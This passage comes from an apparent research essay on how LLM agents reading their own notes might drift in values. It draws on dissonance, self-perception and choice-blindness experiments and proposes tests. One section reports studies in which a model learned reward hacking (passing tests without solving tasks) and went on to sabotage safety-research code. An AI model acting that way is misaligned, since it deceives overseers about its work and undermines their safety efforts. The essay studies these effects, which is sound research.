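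Cummins and colleagues objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They showed that favourable and unfavourable essays moved GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. They also pointed out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that this doesn't require the model to have anything like a self.

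In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human. They had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that the results do not show sentience. They also presented new data that they argue invalidate the evidence behind the objection.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. If another writer's essay moves the ratings, that shows a context effect, which Lehr and colleagues had already allowed for. It would rule out an authorship effect only if that essay moved the ratings as much as GPT-4o's own. It also would not rule out the choice effect, because an essay written by someone else involves no choice by the model. The point about irrelevant prompt features does apply to the choice effect, because the prompt that offered a choice was worded differently from the one that gave an order, and that wording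 was still in the context window when the model rated Putin.

A cleaner test would be to show the model a conversation in which another writer either accepts an invitation to write the essay or obeys an order, and then have the model rate Putin. If the invitation increased the shift as much as in the original experiment, the choice effect would not depend on the model being the author.

### A choice effect in the model but not in people

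GPT-4o showed the choice effect that 39 laboratories did not find in people. *Kernels of Selfhood* presents the model's sensitivity to choice as humanlike, on the grounds that freely chosen acts change human attitudes more than unchosen ones. Its January 2025 preprint cites the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues in support, but its main reference list does not include the replication they reanalysed. If choice makes little or no difference to people in this situation, the model's behaviour matched the older experiments and the textbooks but not how people actually behave.

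Neither the replication nor the GPT-4o studies set out to explain this mismatch, so the following explanations are inferences.

The mismatch is consistent with the model having learned the result from accounts of the experiments. Until 2024, psychologists writing on the subject mostly said that free choice increases attitude change. The prompt was also based on the standard instructions, including the detail that the researchers already had enough essays of one kind. A model that had learned from this literature would reproduce the published effect whether or not the effect is real.

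The result also fits a more ordinary kind of imitation. In everyday writing, people who praise a politician usually like him if they volunteered to do it, but may not if they were ordered to. A model could learn this pattern from novels, news and online arguments without ever reading about Festinger. After apparently volunteering to praise Putin, it would then continue as a sincere admirer might. This explanation resembles self-perception, the main rival to dissonance theory in explaining the effect in humans, except that the model would be continuing a familiar kind of text and would not need to infer anything about itself.

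The wording alone could also explain the result. GPT-4o may respond differently to an invitation that mentions two kinds of essay than to a blunt command, for reasons unrelated to choice. The slightly higher ratings of Putin after the statistics essays make this more plausible.

A defender of dissonance theory can reconcile the two results in another way. The replication may have failed because the instructed students still felt fairly free. People would then have a choice effect, but the experimenters did not coerce anyone enough to reveal it, whereas GPT-4o received an outright demand. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who made the objection about coercion, is also one of the researchers behind the GPT-4o studies. The explanation is coherent, but it assumes that a command makes a model feel less free in the way it does a student, and nothing in the GPT-4o data shows that.

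The result fits least well with the simple view that a model trained on human text will react as people do. If that were so, GPT-4o should have shown an effect of writing the essay and little or no effect of choice. A developer who relies on human research to predict an agent's behaviour therefore needs to consider both what people do and what people have written about it, because the model may match the written accounts where the two differ.

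### Counterarguments labelled as the model's own

GPT-4o wrote the essay and rated Putin in the same conversation. A note-reading agent usually reads its old arguments in a new session, where a label or file name may be the only sign that it wrote them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation on seven models.

The researchers began with 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. In one session, they instructed a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong answer. In a fresh session, the model answered the question without help. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument for the wrong answer and asked again. Half the time the argument had no label, and half the time it came with a note that "this reasoning was produced by you in a separate earlier session" when the model was asked the same question. The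 table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer.

| Model | No label | Labelled as its own | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

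The label made every model more likely to switch, by 7.1 points on average, but for most of them the content had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B had little room to switch more often because it already switched in response to nearly every argument. In the Qwen family, the label had less effect on larger models. GPT-5.1, the only proprietary model in the group, dates from 2025. All seven models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many agents use.

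This looks like an authorship effect, but the comparison was with an unlabelled argument. If an earlier run of the same model had worked through the question and chosen another answer, that would be some evidence that the later answer was wrong. A sensible reader might take a second opinion more seriously than an anonymous paragraph, whoever gave it. To separate this effect from an effect of authorship, the researchers would have needed to test the reasoning with a label attributing it to another model of equal ability that had been asked the same question.

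The label was also misleading because it omitted that the researchers had told the model to defend a wrong answer. It presented an assigned argument as the model's own reasoning, much as the note about shipping fast presented an order as a preference. This experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if the label mentioned the instruction.

Nikeghbal and colleagues also compared each model's reaction to its own unlabelled arguments with its reaction to those of the other six models. The average difference was small, with 50.2% of answers changing after the model's own arguments and 48.6% after the others'. Under Janis and King's explanation, the difference should be larger, because authors should come up with the reasons they find most convincing. GPT-5.1 changed its answer more often after its own arguments (21.3% against 15.5%), but it also wrote the largest share of the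 arguments that worked best on all the models, so the quality of its arguments may explain the gap.

A model's reluctance to write an argument did not make it less likely to be swayed by that kind of argument later. Llama 3.1 8B refused to argue for the wrong answer 41% of the time, more often than any other model, and was the easiest to sway. GPT-5.1 almost never refused and was among the hardest to sway. An agent that objects to writing one-sided material therefore may not read such material critically.

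The experiment tested exam questions with correct answers rather than values, and the results depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over all the conditions, the models abandoned 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in a subject called moral disputes. Most advocacy concerns questions like those in moral disputes, where it is easy to make a plausible case for the other side. The experiment does not show whether a model that switches its answer would also act differently in a later task.

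### When an agent rereads its own advocacy

The page arguing against tests could influence the coding agent at two moments. The first is during the session in which the agent wrote it, while the page and the work that led to it are both still in the context window. If the user asks for the agent's honest opinion then, the situation resembles the GPT-4o experiment, and the answer will probably lean towards what the agent has just written. Asking it to ignore the page may not be enough, since GPT-4o's ratings followed its essays despite such an instruction.

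A student who gave a talk for Janis and King remembered the effort, the reasons he considered and the ones he rejected. By the following week the agent has only the page, much like the students who listened. Self-persuasion in the human sense can therefore reach the new session only through the text, which leaves the context effect of the page and any authorship effect of the label or file name. This is an inference from how such agents work, and it assumes that nobody has since trained the model on its old sessions.

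A context effect is very likely. Essays by other writers moved GPT-4o's ratings, unlabelled arguments moved all seven exam-taking models, and Geng and colleagues' models shifted after reading other people's political writing. An authorship effect is plausible for some models and may be close to zero for others. It is much less certain that inviting the agent to write the page, instead of ordering it to, also makes a difference. The evidence for that comes from one disputed experiment on GPT-4o, in which the model was still in the same conversation.

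The developer can guard against the context effect without resolving the other questions. The simplest precaution is to keep one-sided arguments written at a user's request out of the notes that the agent loads automatically. If the agent needs such a page later, it can store the colleague's case for keeping the tests alongside the page and read both sides. It can also record at the top of the page that a user asked for only one side. That heading is easy to add and keeps the record accurate, but none of these experiments tested whether it would make the agent less likely to adopt the page's conclusion.

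### Dissonance without evidence of discomfort

Dissonance theory attributes the change to discomfort, so it predicts, unlike self-persuasion, that people who can blame their unease on something else should change their attitude less. Some experiments support this, and others found that people changed less after affirming something they value. If discomfort also caused an agent's attitude shifts, a developer could try similar remedies.

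The GPT-4o studies recorded essays and ratings, but did not measure any state that could play the part of discomfort. *Kernels of Selfhood* says that a language model cannot experience the arousal and discomfort usually linked to such attitude changes, and calls the effect a kind of mimicry. The preprint's title refers to "cognitive consistency", which the published title changes to "cognitive dissonance". The earlier term suits the evidence better because it describes the pattern without implying a cause. Without the discomfort, dissonance theory gives a developer a reason to vary choice and justification in a test, but no reason to expect the human remedies to work on an agent.

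Filling the gap would take an intervention inside the model. Asking the model whether it felt uncomfortable would not be enough, because it could have learned what people say in that position.

Even in people, the role of discomfort is uncertain. In the replication, students who argued for the policy said they had felt more conflicted while writing than students with neutral topics (*d* = 0.58) and slightly more uncomfortable (*d* = 0.22). Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that self-perception or self-persuasion alone explains the attitude change, because neither requires discomfort. But the discomfort did not account for the change. Among students who had freely written for the policy, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to it, and controlling for discomfort made the essay's effect larger. The students rated their discomfort only after stating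 their attitude, so some of those who had changed their minds may have felt relieved by then and remembered less discomfort. The researchers also caution that they did not design the study to trace the role of emotion.

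## Testing whether a record of conduct is read as evidence of values

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains attitude change in experiments like Festinger and Carlsmith's without appealing to discomfort. It holds that people infer their attitudes from what they did and the circumstances in which they did it. A note-reading agent may depend on such evidence more than a person does, because its notes are often its only information about an earlier session. If the theory holds for agents, a plain record such as "skipped the tests before the release" could change what an agent does later, even if the record contains no argument or stated preference. The change should be smaller if the record also includes the user's order to hurry.

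### Inferring an attitude from behaviour

In 1967 Bem played 75 students a recording about a student who had done the boring tasks in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. Some heard that he had accepted $1 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun, some heard that he had accepted $20, and some heard only about the tasks. The students then estimated how much he had enjoyed the tasks, on a scale from −5 to +5.

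| | Participants' own ratings (1959) | Observers' estimates (1967) |
|---|---|---|
| Told nobody anything | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Praised the tasks for $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |
| Praised the tasks for $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |

The observers had not lied and had no conflict to relieve, yet their estimates followed a similar pattern. Someone paid $20 to praise a task probably wants the money, but someone paid $1 may well mean it. Bem concluded that the original participants could have worked out their own attitudes in the same way, which doesn't show that they did. The participants had spent an hour doing the tasks, while the observers had only a description.

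The observers gave the student's praise less weight because the $20 explained it. Psychologists call this *discounting*, after Harold Kelley's principle from the early 1970s that people give one cause less credit for an act when another plausible cause is present.

Bem's 1972 statement of self-perception theory limits it to cases where a person's internal cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret. Someone with a toothache can feel the pain directly and doesn't need to infer it from their behavior. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, gives the more typical example of a student who is unsure how he feels about schoolwork compared with listening to music. He might look at what he has been doing to find out.

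It is hard to say whether an agent meets this condition. Its closest equivalent to an internal cue is the set of tendencies it learned in training. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour poorly, which suggests that they have little besides the text in front of them to draw on when they describe themselves. But a model can have a strong tendency that it describes badly, and its notes could then easily change how it describes itself while hardly affecting its choices.

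### When people's self-perceptions shift

Gerald Salancik and Mary Conway (1975) changed how students described their own religiousness by varying the wording of a questionnaire. They asked students which religious and antireligious acts they performed. One version used "on occasion" in the religious items and "frequently" in the antireligious ones, and the other version did the reverse. People more readily agree that they do something on occasion than that they do it frequently, so students with the first version endorsed more religious acts. Afterwards, they also described themselves as more religious. Students received the versions at random, so the two groups' actual conduct should have been similar on average, but the wording led them to recall different parts of it.

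An agent faces something similar whenever its software searches a large store of notes and loads only some of them. A search for "release deadline" might return notes from three hurried sessions and none from the forty in which the agent tested everything. If the agent infers its values from what it reads, the search settings will affect which values it infers.

Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin (1981) measured how well each student's general feeling about being an environmentalist matched their beliefs about it, then used the same kind of wording in a questionnaire about environmental behaviour. The questionnaire changed the self-descriptions of students whose feelings and beliefs matched poorly, but had little effect on those whose attitudes were consistent. This supports Bem's condition. It also means that a tester who picks a value a model has been heavily trained on may find no effect,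 even if self-perception operates for other values.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied discounting in nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out during ordinary play. Children who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got the surprise certificate.

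The usual explanation is that the promised reward gave the children another reason for drawing, so they concluded that they liked drawing less. A surprise reward could not have been a reason to start drawing, and it did not reduce children's interest. The same distinction applies to an agent's notes. "The user told me to hurry" gives a cause for the skipped tests, but "the user thanked me for shipping quickly" only describes what happened afterwards, so it should not lead the agent to discount the skipped tests as evidence of its values.

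People tend to discount others' behaviour too little when it was ordered. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed students essays about Fidel Castro and asked them to estimate the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 to 70. Estimates for the favourable and hostile essays differed by about 42 points when students believed the writer had chosen a side, and by about 21 points when they believed an instructor had assigned it. If students had fully discounted the assigned essays, the second difference would have been zero. A model that learned to interpret behaviour from human writing might make the same mistake. Recording that an action was ordered could then weaken the model's inference about values without preventing it.

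### The contest between self-perception and dissonance

For years psychologists looked for an experiment in which Bem's and Festinger's theories predicted different outcomes. One idea was to remind people of their original attitude before asking them to argue against it. Dissonance theory seemed to predict more attitude change, because the reminder makes the inconsistency more obvious. Self-perception theory seemed to predict less, because people with a clear attitude in mind have no need to infer one. Greenwald (1975) examined tests of this kind and argued that the theories did not make clearly contradictory predictions. If the reminder led to less change, for example, a dissonance theorist could say that people find it harder to give up an attitude they have just recalled, and relieve the discomfort in some other way.

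Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that self-perception explains attitude change when people endorse a position they find acceptable, and that dissonance explains it when they endorse one they reject. People find a range of positions on an issue acceptable, even if they prefer one, and reject others. For example, someone who favours a small tax rise might accept a moderate one but reject an enormous one.

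To test this, they gave some participants a chance to blame any unease on something in their surroundings, which should prevent attitude change if discomfort drives it. Given that chance, participants who freely endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes no more than participants who had little choice. Those who freely endorsed a position they found acceptable still changed more than participants who had little choice, which suggests that discomfort did not contribute to their change.

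David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald questioned the proposal in 1979. In a reply published that year, *On the relationship of data to theory*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper maintained that neither theory alone could explain the existing data. The division is still useful, but its experimental support is now less secure. That support relied on comparing people who had a choice with people who had little, and Vaidis and colleagues found no effect of choice across 39 laboratories. Most of their students opposed the fee increase they wrote about, so the 1977 proposal would assign that experiment to dissonance. But self-perception theory also predicts an effect of choice, because people who were instructed to write an essay should discount it as evidence of their own attitudes. The null result is therefore a problem for both theories, unless the instructed students felt free enough that they didn't discount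 their essays.

Developers can use this division to decide where to look. Most coding models will skip tests on a small script in some circumstances, so doing that falls within the range they accept, while deleting a user's files without asking falls outside it. If the comparison with people holds, records of conduct should more easily shift an agent's choices about actions within that range, and the shift would not require discomfort or anything that plays the same role.

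### Discounting as a calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a careful reader should conclude from a record of skipped tests. Let *S* be the claim that the agent values speed over checking, and let *E* be the recorded behaviour. Then:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the behaviour is for an agent that values speed and for one that doesn't. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the agent values speed. Nearly any agent obeys an order to hurry, so under such an order an agent that values speed would skip the tests with probability 0.95, and one that doesn't would skip them with probability 0.90. Without an order, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.15.

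| What the reader finds | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent values speed |
|---|---|---|
| One note that records the order | 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 | 0.51 |
| One note that omits the order | 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 | 0.80 |
| Three notes on the same event that omit the order, counted as independent | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 0.98 |
| Three notes on the same event that record the order, counted as independent | about 1.18 | 0.54 |

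The agent behaved identically in all four cases. When the note records the order, the behaviour is almost no evidence of the agent's values, which is discounting expressed in numbers. If the note omits the order, a reader who assumes there was none will reason correctly but from the wrong probabilities.

The jump to 0.98 comes from a separate error, which is counting three notes about one session as three pieces of evidence. They are one piece, so the probability should have stayed at 0.80. An agent like OpenClaw's could easily make this error, because it may copy one event from its daily log into MEMORY.md and then into SOUL.md. Recording the order limits the damage here too, since counting a weak piece of evidence three times still adds little.

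A more cautious reader would allow that the note may be incomplete. Suppose users order the agent to hurry in half of all sessions, and the notes never mention it. The two probabilities would then be 0.775 and 0.525, the averages of those with and without an order, and one such note would raise the estimate from 0.5 to only 0.60. The starting estimate also matters, which is one way to express Bem's condition. A reader with good reason to think the agent values checking might start at 0.05 instead of 0.5. One note without the order would then give 0.17, but three miscounted notes would still give 0.77.

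The note in the running example, "I prefer shipping fast to checking", is harder to correct than any of these because it omits both the behaviour and the order. The agent inferred this preference while the order was still in its context window, so it had already failed to discount the behaviour before a later session read the note. A tester therefore needs to check what an agent writes after acting under orders and, separately, how it reads a note that someone else has written to a fixed pattern. The calculation also covers only what a reader should believe, and an agent might conclude that it values speed but still run the tests.

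### How a model treats its own earlier answer

The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues on Gemma 3 12B come close to testing a pure record of conduct, since Gemma was shown only the letter of its earlier answer. Gemma kept an answer more often when it was visible than when it was hidden, but only when the answer was presented as Gemma's own.

The clearest evidence comes from trials in which the researchers also hid the adviser's answer, so Gemma received no new information. Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible. The researchers compared its final confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the level that the available evidence justified. When the first answer was hidden, the average difference was 0.001. When it was visible, Gemma's confidence was too high by 0.21.

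This is the same mistake as counting several notes about one event separately. Gemma's first answer came from its own weights, which were still available when it answered again, so seeing the letter should not have made it more confident. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it, which is close to Bem's idea. The effect also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes the researchers supplied in the prompt. Gemma changed 17.2% of the answers it could see and 33.2% of those it could not.

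In the even-number task, Gemma readily abandoned the wrong answers that the researchers had substituted. This fits Bem's condition, since Gemma could easily answer the question again and so had little need of the record.

The experiments do not test discounting, because no trial gave an external reason for the first answer. A tester could add a trial in which Gemma is told that it chose *b* because the user told it to. If Gemma discounts, the extra confidence should largely disappear.

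The comparison between authors also has a problem. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, they added that this model's accuracy was unknown, but they did not add this to Gemma's own answers. Gemma may therefore have ignored the other answer because its source's accuracy was unknown, and not simply because it came from another model.

In GPT-4o, the effect of seeing its earlier answer almost disappeared when the adviser disagreed. Without advice, the model changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. With opposing advice, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones. If notes work in a similar way, a record of an agent's own conduct might matter most when nothing else in the context is relevant to the choice.

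### Training with an instruction that explains the behaviour

A pattern much closer to discounting appears when developers train a model on bad behaviour. The behaviour can spread, so that a model that learns to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Inoculation prompting* reduces this spread by including an instruction in the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. The developers then test the model without the instruction.

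In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. This would normally teach the model both habits. When the training prompts told it to speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but mostly went back to English once the instruction was gone. Inoculation prompting also reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that passed the given tests without solving the problem. Models wrote less of this code later if the training prompts had explicitly asked for it.

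Anthropic's researchers found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes a model that had learned *reward hacking*, getting a high score on coding tasks without doing them properly. The model also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When a single line in the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

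Of the three bodies of model evidence, this one fits discounting best. The model does the same thing either way, and its general character changes less when an outside reason accounts for the act. In the terms used earlier, the conditions match. The cause could still be much simpler than an inference about oneself. Suppose a model chooses between two actions and gives the one in the training example a probability *p*. In ordinary training on examples, the loss is −log *p*, and the push on the model's score *z* for that action is:

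$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

With the invented numbers from above, a model that doesn't value speed skips the tests with probability 0.90 when ordered to, so the push is 0.10. Without the order, it skips them with probability 0.15, so the push is 0.85. When an instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training has little left to change. Wichers and colleagues' results support this account, because instructions worked better when they drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training.

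That account may not fully explain the Anthropic result, where the model kept hacking almost constantly. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that permission breaks a learned association between cheating and being generally untrustworthy. Their explanation is closer to Bem's idea that what an act implies about whoever performs it depends on the circumstances.

All three studies changed the model's weights, but an agent's weights stay fixed while it reads its notes. The results therefore don't show that the sentence "the user told me to hurry" will protect an agent that only reads it. They matter more directly if a developer later trains a model on stored sessions. Cutting the user's orders from those transcripts to save space could then teach the model that it skips tests by choice.

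### Simulated actors that follow a theory

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* comes closest to having a language model follow Bem's own account. The researchers built simulated participants on Gemma 2, a 2024 model, and wrote a different reasoning procedure for each theory. One participant followed Festinger and looked for conflicts among its attitudes, beliefs and acts. Another followed Elliot Aronson, who thought dissonance arises mainly when people threaten their view of themselves as good or competent. The Bem participant asked itself what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in, and what such a person would do. A fourth participant had no such procedure.

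The table shows how each actor rated the boring task for enjoyment. The researchers raised the payments to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation and ran each condition 50 times.

| | Small payment | Large payment | No request to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1959 | +1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger actor | +0.92 | +0.09 | +0.22 |
| Aronson actor | +0.77 | +0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem actor | +0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
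| Actor with no theory | +1.15 | +1.33 | +0.40 |

The scripted actors also reproduced an experiment in which people who expected to have to eat a worm tended to go through with it even after the experimenter offered them a way out. The Bem actor ate the worm in 86% of runs, and the actor with no theory never did.

These results show that Bem's theory, written out as steps, is enough to produce the classic findings in a model. They can't show that it is the right theory, because the two dissonance procedures also produced those findings. Nor do they show that a model follows Bem's theory unprompted. The researchers say the effects come from the structure they built and not from the model alone.

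The researchers also adjusted the simulations until the effects appeared. In early runs, some actors treated the boring task as meditation, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. Others helped the experimenter out of kindness, whatever the payment, so the researchers wrote into the actors' memories that $5 was very little and $200 was generous. The difference between the Bem actor's two ratings looks like discounting, but the researchers had supplied the judgement that discounting depends on.

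*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* describes the actor with no theory as showing no attitude change in any condition. Yet this actor rated the task 0.75 points higher after agreeing to praise it for $5 than when nobody had asked it to lie, a gap of about four times its standard error. The large payment did not reduce the rating. An ordinary note-reading agent resembles this actor more than the others, and the record of having agreed to praise the task seems to have raised the rating without any discounting. The increase may be a simple context effect, since the word "enjoyable" was now in the actor's memory. The result comes from one small model in a heavily scripted setting, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will discount just because its notes contain the cause.

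A template that tells an agent to update a file as it learns who it is covers only one of the three questions, the one about what kind of person it is. A developer could add the question about the situation by asking the agent to record who requested an action and what constraints applied before it draws any conclusion about itself. It would be easy to check whether this leads to better notes, but the simulations did not compare the questions one by one.

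### A test for discounting in notes

To see whether a note-reading agent discounts, a tester can give it notes that differ only in the circumstances they record, and count how often it runs the tests on later tasks with no deadline:

- "I skipped the tests before the release."
- "I skipped the tests before the release. The user had ordered me to hurry."
- "I skipped the tests before the release. The user had ordered me to run them."
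- "I skipped the tests before the release. The user had asked for a blue logo."

An agent that discounts past conduct when it has an outside explanation should run the tests more often after reading the note about hurrying than after reading the bare record. It should run them less often after the note about disobeying, because skipping tests against orders is stronger evidence of its preferences. The remark about the logo doesn't explain why the tests were skipped, so it shows whether extra text alone weakens the record's effect.

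The later tasks should come from a different user. Otherwise, an agent that reads about the order to skip tests may skip them because it expects the same person to be in a hurry again, which would hide any discounting. The order to run tests raises the reverse problem, since the agent may run them just because it has started obeying that order.

Bem's theory holds that people judge themselves much as an observer would. It therefore also predicts that an agent should reach the same conclusion about the values of whoever skipped the tests, whether the note carries its own name or another agent's. The name should affect only what the agent does next, since learning that a colleague is hasty gives it no reason to hurry. The tester can ask the agent what the writer of the note values, and measure the agent's own choices in separate sessions. If both names change those choices equally, the effect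 comes from the note's content rather than from whose name it carries. This comparison works best if the other agent runs on a different model, because an agent that reads about a copy of itself has some reason to think that the record describes its own tendencies too.

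## Testing whether a false record of one's own choices is accepted

Suppose the coding agent chooses a full test run, which takes an hour, over a quick check of the main features. At the end of the session, the software condenses the conversation into a note and mistakenly stores "I chose the quick check." Someone with access to the file could make the same change on purpose. A week later, a user asks the agent why it preferred the quick check.

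The agent might object that it chose the other option, or it might give reasons for a preference it never had. Recording the user's orders would not protect it, because the note misstates the agent's choice. Psychologists have put people in a similar position, originally with a card trick.

### The switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly reversed the outcome:

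1. The experimenter shows two photographs. Behind each one is a hidden card with the other face on it.
2. The participant points at the face they prefer.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they rejected, and explains why they chose it.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches they reported only in an interview afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more switches than those who had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

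Raters who did not know which choices had been switched found the explanations for them as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn one. Their first choice still affected their explanation, even though they didn't object to the switch.

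Few people have much at stake in judging a stranger's face, so Lars Hall and colleagues turned to surveys of moral opinions in 2012 and political opinions in 2013. They reversed some of the answers before asking people to discuss them. Participants accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* describes a series of such studies, all carried out close to real elections.

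*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites pupil-size measurements suggesting that some participants detect a switch without reporting it. Someone who notices the switch and politely plays along should keep their original preference, so people's later choices are more informative than whether they object.

### Later choices between the same faces

It is hard to show that a choice changes a preference, because the choice also reveals a preference that was already there. In many older experiments, people rated some objects, chose between two they had rated similarly, and then rated everything again. The rating of the chosen object usually rose and that of the rejected one fell. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern appears even when people make both sets of ratings before choosing, so the choice can't have caused it. Ratings are imprecise, and the choice helps to show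 which object the person liked better all along.

A tester faces the same problem with an agent. If the agent picks the full run, records this correctly and picks it again the next week, the note may have had no influence, because the same weights produced both choices. The tester can separate the note's effect from the tendency that led to the original choice by reversing the record at random.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used the card trick to do this with 40 people. Participants chose between faces, explained some of their choices and rated both faces in those pairs. They then went through all the pairs again, this time without switches, and finally rated the faces one at a time.

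When the experimenter had not switched the cards, participants picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a switch, they returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time, a figure that includes the third of switches they detected at some point. When they did not detect the switch, they returned to their original choice 43.8% of the time, so they more often picked the face they had first rejected.

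The final ratings changed less. Participants gave an average rating of 5.2 out of 10 to faces they had rejected but then received as their choice, compared with 4.6 for other rejected faces. Ratings of the faces they had actually chosen did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

All of this happened in one sitting. Another study of choices between faces, by Taya and colleagues in 2014, found a change in preference that had disappeared a week later.

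### Political attitudes a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer-lasting effect. In the first experiment, 140 people in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve political statements, such as a proposal to return control of schools from local authorities to the state. The experimenter then went over four answers with each person. The tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to oppose it.

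Half of the participants only read out the statement and the position shown, while the rest also explained why they held that position. All participants could press a button to change an answer. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

Participants accepted 51.6% of the switched answers in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second. The table shows how many points opinions moved towards the switched answer on a 100-point scale. The figures are sums of estimates from the researchers' combined analysis.

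| What the participant did | After a few minutes | After about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the answer, not asked for reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected the answer, asked for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted the answer, not asked for reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted the answer and argued for it | 30.3 | 20.2 |

A week after accepting a switched answer, participants were on the opposite side of the midline from their original opinion in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For unswitched answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

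Arguing for the switched answer seems to have added about ten points, which is consistent with self-persuasion. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to accept or correct an answer. Those who had to give reasons corrected more of the switches, 53.3% compared with 43.6% in the first experiment. If explaining helped people with firm opinions spot the mistake, those who still accepted it may have been easier to move anyway. Across all the switched answers, corrected or not, asking for reasons made no statistically significant difference in either experiment.

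People's initial confidence did not clearly predict how far their opinions moved, which counts against the idea that the arguers who accepted a false record were simply less sure of themselves. If each additional reason persuaded people a little more, those who spent longer arguing for an accepted answer might have moved further, but they did not. It remains plausible that giving reasons strengthens a false record once someone has accepted it, though being asked for reasons might also give people a better chance to reject it in the first place.

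The experiment also does not isolate an authorship effect, because no group saw the switched answers presented as another person's opinion. Some participants may have tried to repeat the answer they remembered giving, although this is less likely after a week than after a few minutes.

### Human annotators and fifteen language models

Wu tried the procedure on people and on models, using a task from language model training. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers then train a model to produce responses like the ones the annotators prefer.

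Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, they were shown the response they had rejected on the next page, told they had selected it as the better one, and asked to justify the choice. The workers noticed 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none of theirs. One worker, who had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, praised the substitute as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

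The reasons matched the substituted response in 21% of cases and the original response in 34.5%. As with the photographs, some people apparently remembered why they had made their real choice without noticing that the page contradicted it. (Language models did the initial sorting of the reasons, and Wu then had the results checked.)

The fifteen models compared 200 pairs of responses. For each pair, the model picked one response and gave its reasons. In the next message, the model was told it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and was asked to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false choice as their own in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

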